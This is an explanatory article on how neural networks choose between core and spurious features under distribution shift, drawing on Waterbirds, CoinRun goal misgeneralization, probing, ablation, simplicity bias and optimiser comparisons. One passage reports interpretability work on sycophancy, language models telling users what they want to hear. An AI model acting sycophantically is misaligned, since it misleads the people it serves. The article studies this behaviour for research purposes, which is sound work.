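# How Neural Networks Select an Internal Representation Under Distribution Shift

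## What it means to select a representation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones on a set of examples. The trained network often contains more than one internal pattern that could produce the right answer. For example, a network that sorts photographs of birds may contain one pattern that varies with the bird's shape and another that varies with the background. As long as gulls appear over water and woodpeckers among trees, both patterns lead to the same answer, so the answers don't show which one determines the output. In a photograph of a gull in a forest, the patterns disagree, and the output depends on one of them or on a blend.

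A representation is a pattern of activations in a neural network that carries information about the input or the task. Representation selection is the process that determines which representation the network uses to produce its output. It matters most under distribution shift, when the inputs a network receives differ from those it was trained on, because representations that led to the same outputs in training can then lead to different ones.

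### Activations, directions and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, called activations, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights stay the same once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

A list of a thousand activations also marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, where inputs with similar properties land near one another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cat pictures, which form a cluster because they all score highly on properties such as furriness and pointed ears. These properties are called features, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space along which its value changes. The feature's value for a given input is z = s · h, where h is the activation vector and s is a vector of length 1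 in the feature's direction, so z is the activation's coordinate along s. For h = (2, 5) and s = (1, 0), z = 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces its popularity in machine learning to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The hypothesis holds often enough to be useful, but it has exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and a single direction cannot capture a position on a circle.

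Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps an activation vector for each one. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. Every head and MLP reads the vector and adds its result to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) breaks each addition down into fixed directions, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, whether or not anything reads it. The stream can therefore hold a good deal of information that the answer never depends on.

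### Birds on land and water

The standard image example comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenery from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forest, according to the description in *Just Train Twice* (2021). The task is to name the type of bird. *SwordBench* (2026) gives the number of training images of each sort:

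| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on each background, so the same rule would be right only half the time.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on these images. It classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% averaged over the mix of backgrounds it had trained on, but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

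Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that the network learns much more than backgrounds. Their network, trained on the same 95% mix, scored 73.8% on its worst group. When they replaced the scenery in the test images with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7% with no further training. A second network, which had never seen a bird against a mismatched background, went from 38.4% to 94% after the same change. Both networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That pretraining may have supplied some of the bird features, though Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without it.

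They also found that the score for a whole image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird contributes +1 if it is a waterbird and −1 if it is a landbird, the background contributes +2 for water and −2 for land, and the network answers "waterbird" when the total is positive. A gull at sea scores 1 + 2 = 3, so the network correctly calls it a waterbird. A gull in a forest scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird. On a grey background, which contributes nothing, the gull scores 1 and the network classifies it correctly.

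### Three properties of a feature

This small network has a correct bird feature, but another feature determines its output. Describing such cases requires distinguishing three properties. A feature is *decodable* if a simple classifier trained on the activations can recover it. It is *used* if it has a causal effect on the output when the network runs without edits. It is *relevant* if it defines the intended task and so stays valid when the inputs change. A relevant feature is also called a core feature, and a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not after the shift is called spurious.

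Whether a feature is relevant depends on what the people who set the task intended, so no measurement inside the network can establish it. If the task were to name the scenery instead of the bird, the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. Whether a feature can be decoded from the network's activations and whether the network uses it are facts about the network, and each needs its own test.

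### Probes, ablation and interchange

Researchers use a probe to test for decodability. They freeze the network, run it on labelled inputs, record the activations at some layer and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. For Waterbirds, the label could be the type of bird or the type of background. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the layer carries the information in an accessible form, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses it.

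To test whether a network uses a representation, a researcher has to change something inside the network. In ablation, the researcher removes or neutralises a component or a direction and observes how the output changes. An activation always has some value, so removing it means replacing that value with another. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on some other input.

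Ahmad and colleagues measure all of these interventions on one scale, the dose λ. Suppose an activation equals 2 on the input under study and 6 on a matched input with the opposite answer. The midpoint, m = 4, favours neither answer, and the difference is Δ = 6 − 2 = 4. Inserting the value v gives a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Leaving the activation at 2 gives λ = 1, the normal signal. Inserting 6 gives λ = −1, the signal reversed, and inserting 4 gives λ = 0, no signal. Setting the activation to zero, which is supposed to delete the signal, gives λ = 2 × 4/4 = 2 and doubles it instead. With other starting values, zero ablation could weaken the signal or reverse it, so an ablation result means little unless the dose is known.

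An interchange intervention takes the replacement value from a real run on a chosen input, the donor. To exchange a single feature, the researcher edits the activation vector h as follows:

h' = h + (z_donor − z_own)s

Here s is the unit direction for the feature, z_own is the coordinate of h along s, and z_donor is the donor's coordinate. If h = (2, 5), s = (1, 0) and z_donor = 7, the edit adds (7 − 2) × (1, 0), giving h' = (7, 5). Feature directions seldom line up with a single activation like this. If s = (0.6, 0.8) instead, the coordinate of h is 1.2 + 4 = 5.2, so the edit adds 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8), giving h' = (3.08, 6.44). Both activations change, the coordinate along s becomes 7, and the component perpendicular to s stays the same.

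In the bird example, h could come from the gull in the forest and the donor value from a gull at sea, with s as the background direction. If the edit changes the answer from "landbird" to "waterbird", the answer depends on that coordinate. Some features need several directions. For those, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses r' = (I − QᵀQ)r_own + QᵀQ r_donor, where the rows of Q are the directions. With a single row s, this reduces to the formula above.

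Interchange is a narrower test than steering, in which a researcher adds a large multiple of a direction to see whether the output changes. Steering can change the output even when the network hardly depends on that direction. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports an example for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Adding a few directions to neutral runs recovered 0.98 of the behavioural shift for one form of sycophancy and 0.86 for another, but removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%.

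### Why none of the three implies another

Networks trained on Waterbirds use the background even though it is irrelevant, and networks can also fail to use relevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a piece of clothing in the bottom half. The task was to classify the clothing, but the digit predicted the label perfectly in training. On test images where the halves disagreed, the worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a new classifier trained on the networks' final features could identify the clothing with high accuracy.

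Networks also encode information that is useless for their training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still detected tense with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, compared with 80 to 83% for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With randomly initialized vectors, it fell to between 60 and 63%.

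Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether small transformers use the information that probes can decode from them. The models learned to close nested brackets in the right order, a task in which a program can compute every hidden quantity exactly. Probes recovered each position's nesting depth, but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the model. Cutting only the attention link from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while cutting a random link lowered it by 1.4.

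Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, only a few parts of it may matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many small features, to find what the probe relied on. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. The gap was smaller when the team chose the features on one half of the data and measured their effect on the other, with 12.2% of answers flipped for features on both lists and 8.5% for those only on the probe's list.

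A probe can miss a feature that is relevant to the task. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave a small network two cues to the label. One was easy to extract, while the other matched the label 90% of the time but required combining several inputs in a parity-like rule (XOR). Probes recovered the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it.

The same experiment shows that a network can use a cue that is not decodable at every layer. The hard cue has no linear relation to the raw input, so a linear probe on the input could not decode it, even if the network later computes the cue and uses it. Decodability therefore depends on the layer and the type of probe.

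### Two copies of one feature

Ablation can also miss a feature that the network uses. Suppose two units in the bird network are both 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and the output follows the larger value. When the input is a gull, setting either unit alone to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other unit is still 1. Setting both to 0 makes the network classify the gull as a landbird. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither affects the output, although together they determine it.

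Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown. Mueller recommends testing both by removing a value and by inserting one. In the bird network, both units are 0 for a sparrow. Inserting a 1 into either unit raises the larger value to 1 and flips the answer, which reveals an effect that removing a single unit does not.

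Exact duplication may be rare. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that contributions to an output usually add up, so each one has some measurable effect. Partial duplication is easier to find. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model built from explicit logical units. Ablating the unit that distinguishes function words from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of prediction error. Removing the whole function-word direction from the layer's output, and so from every unit that carried it, increased prediction error 148 times as much as removing a random direction.

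In other cases, a second component seems to take over only after the first is disabled. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence with the right person's name. Disabling all the attention heads that copy the name to the output lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads, which the team called backups, copied it instead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described the same pattern for entire attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

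Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backup components take over when the main one is ablated. They argue that these components already oppose the main one in the unedited model, and that ablating it removes the opposition. If the main component adds 5 to a score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2, the score is 3. Removing the main component also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls by only 3 and the component looks weaker than it is. On a true-or-false task in four language models, 68 of 81 directions responded in proportion to the main component's signal, 52 of them as counterweights. The proportionality holds only within the range of values that activations naturally take. The team also selected the directions for their visible link to words for truth and falsity, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

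An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model doesn't use what was removed. In the bracket transformers, removing the depth and distance directions from the residual stream had little effect, but when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs to the attention calculation, they found that those directions help to compute the crucial link.

### Selection by training and selection at run time

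In the bird example, training selected the representation by fixing the weight of the bird at 1 and of the background at 2 for every photograph. These weights, rather than anything particular to the picture of the gull in the forest, make the network favour the scenery. Training doesn't necessarily favour the more reliable cue. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, the network relied more on an easy cue that matched the label 80% of the time than on a hard cue that matched it 90% of the time.

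Selection can also happen at run time, when the input determines which of several learned behaviours the network expresses. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B prompts that contradicted what it had learned in training. The model followed claims stated with certainty, such as "The grass is definitely purple", 90% of the time, and the same claims presented as unverified rumours 14% of the time. The weights were identical in both cases, and only the activations differed. A selection signal is an internal variable whose value determines which behaviour the network expresses. Shih and colleagues cite earlier work by Minder and colleagues that found a candidate, a single direction that controls how far a model follows its prompt.

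A bird classifier could also work this way. Suppose it trained on colour photographs taken by day, in which plumage identifies the bird, and on infrared images taken at night, in which only the outline does. It might learn a signal that distinguishes the two kinds of image, and rely on plumage or outline depending on the signal's value. Training would still determine what the signal responds to, but the classifier would select between plumage and outline separately for each image.

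### Four ways to fail under shift

When a network gives wrong answers on new inputs, the fault can lie in four places.

The network may never have learned the relevant feature. Kirichenko and colleagues came close to this case when they trained on images that paired a digit with a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, they could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy. A researcher can check for this failure by training new probes at several layers on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. If even flexible probes fail, there is probably nothing to reweight, and the network needs further training.

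The network may have learned the relevant feature but given it too little weight, as with Waterbirds. In that case, probes can still identify the type of bird in photographs with misleading backgrounds, but swapping the coordinate for the background changes the network's output more than swapping the coordinate for the bird. The fix can be as small as retraining only the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

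The selection signal may take the wrong value on a new input. For example, a photograph taken in thick fog is grey and low in contrast, so the day-and-night classifier's signal is close to its infrared value, and the network relies on the outline although the plumage is still visible. A false claim worded with authority has a similar effect on a language model. One can test for this error by copying the signal's coordinate from an ordinary daytime photograph into the network's run on the foggy one. If the answer recovers, the features were intact and the network selected the wrong one.

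Lastly, the feature itself may respond differently to new inputs. A bird half hidden by reeds may produce a much weaker waterbird value than the birds in the training set did, so the model can use the right feature with the right weight and still get the wrong value. Sharma and colleagues saw this in their bracket models. On longer or deeper strings, probes for depth and distance still ranked positions roughly in order but gave poor absolute values. Accuracy on the task stayed at 99.4% or better because the models got the answer through the attention link, which still worked. A model that depended on the depth values might have become less accurate. Huang and colleagues report a drop in accuracy on a task where models judge whether a price falls between two bounds. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered accuracy, even though the currency has no bearing on the comparison.

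A single test may not distinguish these failures. A probe trained on the old inputs fails on the new ones whether the feature is missing or has drifted, and only a second probe, trained on the new inputs, can tell which has happened. A selection signal is also a feature, so a signal with the wrong value is a case of drift. It deserves its own category because one wrong coordinate switches the answer to a different rule while every other feature keeps its proper value.

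## Several rules fit the training data: which one is learned

If every waterbird in a training set appears over water and every landbird over land, a network can classify the photographs correctly by either the scenery or the bird's shape. Training changes the weights only to reduce errors on the examples, so the examples give no reason to switch from one rule to the other. This is an example of underdetermination, in which two or more rules agree on every training input but disagree on some other input, so the training data alone do not determine which rule the network learns.

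More photographs of the same kind would not determine which rule the network learns, and both rules would score perfectly on a test set from the same source. The choice has to depend on something else, such as the network's architecture, starting weights or training algorithm.

A few exceptions to a rule in the training data do not always stop a network from learning that rule. On Waterbirds, a large network can learn the scenery rule and memorise the 240 images that break it, which fits the training set as well as the shape rule does. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained behaved much as if it had done this.

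Underdetermination differs from overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples and loses accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The scenery rule keeps its accuracy on new examples until the pairing of birds and backgrounds changes. Underdetermination also differs from a lack of ability, because a network that sorts by scenery may still be able to recognise shapes.

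### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error which actions earn reward. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else earns a reward. In all 100,000 different program-generated training levels, the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall.

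"Go to the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at random reachable places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. It could cross levels it had never seen, so it had not overfitted, and it was capable of reaching the coin, but it pursued the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralization.

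Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The original agent did not ignore the coin entirely. It missed the coin somewhat less often than the team calculated a character that could not see it would.

Two of their other games show what kinds of rule an agent can learn. In a maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead, so the agent could match the old target's shape or its colour. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.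 In training, collecting keys had been a reliable step towards reward, and the occasion for it had come up more often than the occasion to open a chest.

It can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability by behaviour alone, so the team also proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations of a character's path. Either the character is an agent with a goal that makes the path likely, or it is a device that reacts to its immediate surroundings in a fixed way. If reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable, the goal has misgeneralized. The team tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so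 the test is more useful for defining goal misgeneralization than for detecting it.

### Cues that always agree

Even if every level ever made had the coin at its end, there would still be a fact about whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the end of the level. The trained weights define an output for every possible input, including levels nobody has built, so they already determine what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

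Finding out which rule a network learned requires inputs on which the candidate rules lead to different behavior. Moving the coin separates "go to the coin" from "go right", but not "go right" from "go to the end wall". Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a wall that the character could pass through. The character reached the wall 114 times and continued to the right, through the wall, every time.

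The same network had a second output, called the critic, which estimates future reward and is used by the training algorithm to improve the agent's actions. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The actions therefore followed "go right" while the critic followed "go to the wall", even though both outputs drew on the same image-processing layers, so a claim about which cue a network uses has to specify the output.

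Some cues agree in every possible input. Every triangle has three sides and three corners, so no drawing can show whether a classifier counts sides or corners, but its internals might. If the network represents the number of sides and the number of corners in separate coordinates, an interchange intervention can set them to a combination of values that no drawing produces. If only the corner coordinate changes the answer, the network uses corners, though this never affects its answer on a real drawing. If a single coordinate represents both, the network doesn't use one rather than the other.

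A network can also learn a mixture of rules. Suppose its output is w₁a₁z + w₂a₂z, where z is the information that two cues share, a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the cues in the input, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Many pairs of weights give the same output. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Here the two gradients are in the ratio a₁ to a₂, so weights that start at zero stay in that ratio. The cues' contributions to the output, w₁a₁z and w₂a₂z, are then in the ratio a₁² to a₂². If one cue is twice as strong in the input as the other, it contributes four times as much to the output, although both predict the label equally well.

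Hermann and Lampinen found a similar bias in image classifiers in 2020. They trained networks on pictures in which two properties, such as shape and colour, both predicted the label perfectly. After training, a probe could always decode one property much better than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The three properties ranked the same way in untrained networks, so the architecture had favoured one rule before the network saw any examples. Training sometimes made the less decodable property harder to decode than it had been at the start, even though it also predicted the label perfectly.

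### Predictivity and availability

Cues that never disagree are an extreme case. Usually one cue is at least slightly more reliable than the other. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which cue a network relies on: predictivity, which is how often a feature matches the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

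They generated artificial data in which they could change one quantity and hold the other fixed. Each example had a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core cue z_c and a shortcut cue z_s. The sign of the core cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut cue matched it at most that often. The network received only a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

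Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors. Raising α_s widens the shortcut's range in the input without making it more predictive of the label, so the ratio α_s/α_c determines the shortcut's relative availability.

Some reliance on the shortcut is correct in this setting, because the shortcut carries information that the core cue lacks. When the core cue is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the best possible classifier weights the core cue about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut. The team therefore measured each network's reliance on the shortcut over a grid of 900 test points and subtracted the reliance of the best possible classifier. They call the difference the shortcut bias. It ranges from −1 to +1 and is 0 when a network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the best possible classifier does.

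When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input, they still relied on it too much, especially the deeper networks. Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the size of each object in pixels set its availability. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the network used on Waterbirds, over-relied on the larger object even when that object was the less reliable cue. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than birds do, which may partly explain why networks depend on them.

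Models without nonlinear units showed little of this bias. For very wide two-layer networks, the team proved, with some approximations, that the bias is absent in linear networks and present in networks with ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit. This is consistent with the tilt in the linear example above, where the two cues never disagreed and so the data did not determine the weights. When the cues sometimes disagree, one pair of weights fits the data best, and a linear model can reach it however strong each cue is.

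Availability is harder to define than predictivity. If it meant only "whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity warrants", it would explain nothing. Hermann and colleagues avoided this circularity by choosing how to manipulate availability before they trained any networks. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) collects other researchers' measures of simplicity, a closely related idea. These include the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature, and how well a probe decodes the feature before training. Paren expects these measures to agree closely in practice, except on functions constructed to make them disagree.

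In real data, a shortcut's availability is difficult to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose with that correlation. In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, and the majority class became a shortcut of its own. The availability measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another.

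### Simplicity as compression

Predictivity and availability pull against each other, and some common unit is needed to say which will win. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use bits. Imagine sending the labels of a training set to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a rule and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. The total cost is

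total bits = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × bits per example

One hypothesis is that a trained network relies on the feature whose rule gives the shortest total description, counting both the rule and its errors on the training data. The description of the rule has a fixed length, while the description of its errors grows with the data. A simple but unreliable rule can therefore have the shortest total description for a small training set, but a longer one than a complicated, accurate rule for a large set.

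For example, suppose a spurious rule takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of examples. Given this rule, encoding a label takes log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits when the rule is right and log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits when it is wrong, so the average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits per example. A core rule that makes no errors might take 1,000 bits to describe, but the labels then take no additional bits to encode.

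| Training examples | Spurious rule (bits) | Core rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 286 = 386 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 100 + 859 = 959 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 100 + 1,432 = 1,532 | 1,000 |

The core rule gives the shorter total description once encoding the spurious rule's errors takes 900 bits, which happens after about 3,140 examples. If the spurious rule is wrong on 10% of examples, encoding its errors takes 0.469 bits per example, and the core rule does so after about 1,920. If the spurious rule is never wrong in training, there are no errors to encode, and the core rule never gives the shorter description, however large the training set. The account concerns classification, but it fits what happened in CoinRun, where an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end did not learn to go for the coin.

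By the same arithmetic, encoding the scenery rule's errors on the 4,795 Waterbirds images takes about 1,370 bits. A rule based on the bird would give a shorter total description only if the rule itself took fewer than 1,370 more bits to describe than the scenery rule. The difference between the two rules' descriptions could be small for a network that starts from pretrained weights, since Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies part of the description.

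They measured a feature's description length by how quickly a network learns it, so a feature learned from a few examples has a short description. They trained networks on increasingly large datasets in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra error on new examples before the network had fully learned the feature. They then used the description lengths to predict the training-set size at which a network given all the features would switch from one to another, and trained networks to see where the switch occurred.

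The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one version, the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time, and its shape always did. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on many relied on shape. Across all the configurations tested, the predicted and measured switching points were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched to shape with fewer images, as in the worked example. The predicted switch was sudden, but the real networks switched gradually and used both features in between.

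More data can also make a network less robust. In another version, the digit matched the label only 85% of the time, and colour had no overall relation to the label. But each image also carried one of 100 patterns in its last column of pixels, and the pattern revealed how colour and label were related in that image. A network had to memorise all the patterns to use them, which was worthwhile only with a large training set. Networks trained on medium-sized sets relied on the digit, while those trained on large sets relied on the patterns, which would be useless on images from another source.

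These were small networks with two hidden layers, and the team chose features that it could isolate in advance. Real images contain many overlapping, partly reliable features, which the account does not yet cover. Factors other than the number of examples also matter. Paren trained transformers on a task in which the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A transformer with 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps did better than a wider one with 240,000 examples and 20,000 steps, because greater variety in the data slowed training. The effect shrank but did not disappear when training time grew in proportion to the data.

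Techniques that discourage complexity can increase reliance on a shortcut even when the data determine the right answer. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear models whose inputs have a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue background behind it. They measured reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object and checking whether the output still varied with the original label. With enough data and no restriction on the weights, the average reliance was zero. Practitioners often add regularisation, a penalty on large weights that tends to improve accuracy on new data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, for normally distributed data, the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source leaves the model partly reliant on the background, and that this reliance rises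 with the penalty in the surrounding range.

### Why gradient descent learns the shortcut first

The compression account compares finished rules and does not describe how training reaches them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) covers the whole training process for one task. An input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they are the same (the XOR rule). The third value, x₃, is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share q of the examples. The remaining values are random.

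The network starts learning the shortcut first because the early steps of gradient descent from small random weights depend mainly on the average of y times each input. If q = 0.1, the average of y × x₃ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The averages of y × x₁ and y × x₂ are 0, because x₁ and x₂ are each +1 equally often for both labels. The weights on x₃ therefore start to grow at once, while the weights on x₁ and x₂ depend on an interaction that barely affects the output at first.

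LaBonte and Muthukumar describe three phases of training. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that makes the unit's output helpful. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially and become larger than all the others. Finally, the network classifies most examples so confidently that they produce hardly any gradient, which slows learning and keeps the XOR feature small.

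The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The network has two layers of weights, ReLU units (which output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) and small random starting weights.
- The algorithm trains both layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at each step, and every batch is new.
- The batches are large, with many more than d × (log d)⁶ examples, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is small.
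- The share of exceptions, q, is far below 1/log d, so it shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer.

With high probability, after a number of steps proportional to log d divided by the learning rate, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it does not. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network learns XOR in about as many steps. The shortcut is therefore not only learned first but also prevents the network from learning XOR in that time.

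The condition on q is the restrictive one, because in data such as Waterbirds the share of exceptions is fixed at about 5%. Only the last phase of the proof needs that condition, so the shortcut's early exponential growth also holds for a fixed share. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR as well while keeping the shortcut, with separate groups of units carrying the two features. The Waterbirds networks ended in a similar state, with a good bird feature alongside a background feature that overrode it.

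### The choice of optimiser

The proof concerns SGD, but most large models are trained with other optimisers (training algorithms). The most common, Adam, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient is 1 for a weight on the shortcut and 0.01 for a weight on the core feature, SGD moves the shortcut weight 100 times as far, while Adam moves both by about the same amount. Adam might therefore learn the core feature sooner than SGD.

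Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, argue that it does. For a two-layer network on simple clusters of points, they proved that gradient descent ends up using one of two informative inputs, whereas a simplified Adam uses both. They then compared SGD and Adam in experiments:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch that misleads at test time: accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
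| Digit above a vehicle, where the vehicle is the core feature: worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same networks, with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| The same networks, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Artificial binary inputs with a simple shortcut: accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other standard datasets. In the test with vehicles, however, the network trained with Adam got only 14.2% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 50% for random guessing. It still relied mostly on the digit, and the larger gain was in information that its final layer could have used but mostly didn't.

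Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, dispute the general conclusion. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It splits each update into independent directions and gives them all the same size, which evens out learning more than Adam does. In linear networks, gradient descent learns patterns in the data in order of strength, strongest first, whereas a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

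Their test used handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. The handwriting and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly in training, so the data did not determine which one a network should use. They then tested the networks on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit. The SGD-trained network more often followed the handwriting, and the Muon-trained network more often followed the pixel. On images without the extra pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy during training than Muon or Adam. Finding that peak requires test images without the shortcut, which a practitioner may not have.

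When the team made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD. This largely reconciles the two sets of results. SGD concentrates on whichever feature is strongest in the input, which helps if that is the core feature and hurts if it is the shortcut. The benchmarks that Vasudeva and colleagues used all pair a simple shortcut with a harder core feature, and an optimiser that spreads learning more evenly does better on them. When the shortcut is faint and the core feature is strong, SGD does better, because more even learning gives the shortcut more influence.

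Spreading learning evenly has another drawback. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. A model can learn each step size separately or one rule for all of them, and either approach fits the training data. The model trained with SGD continued sequences in steps of −2, which it had never seen, nearly as well as those in steps of 2. The model trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2.

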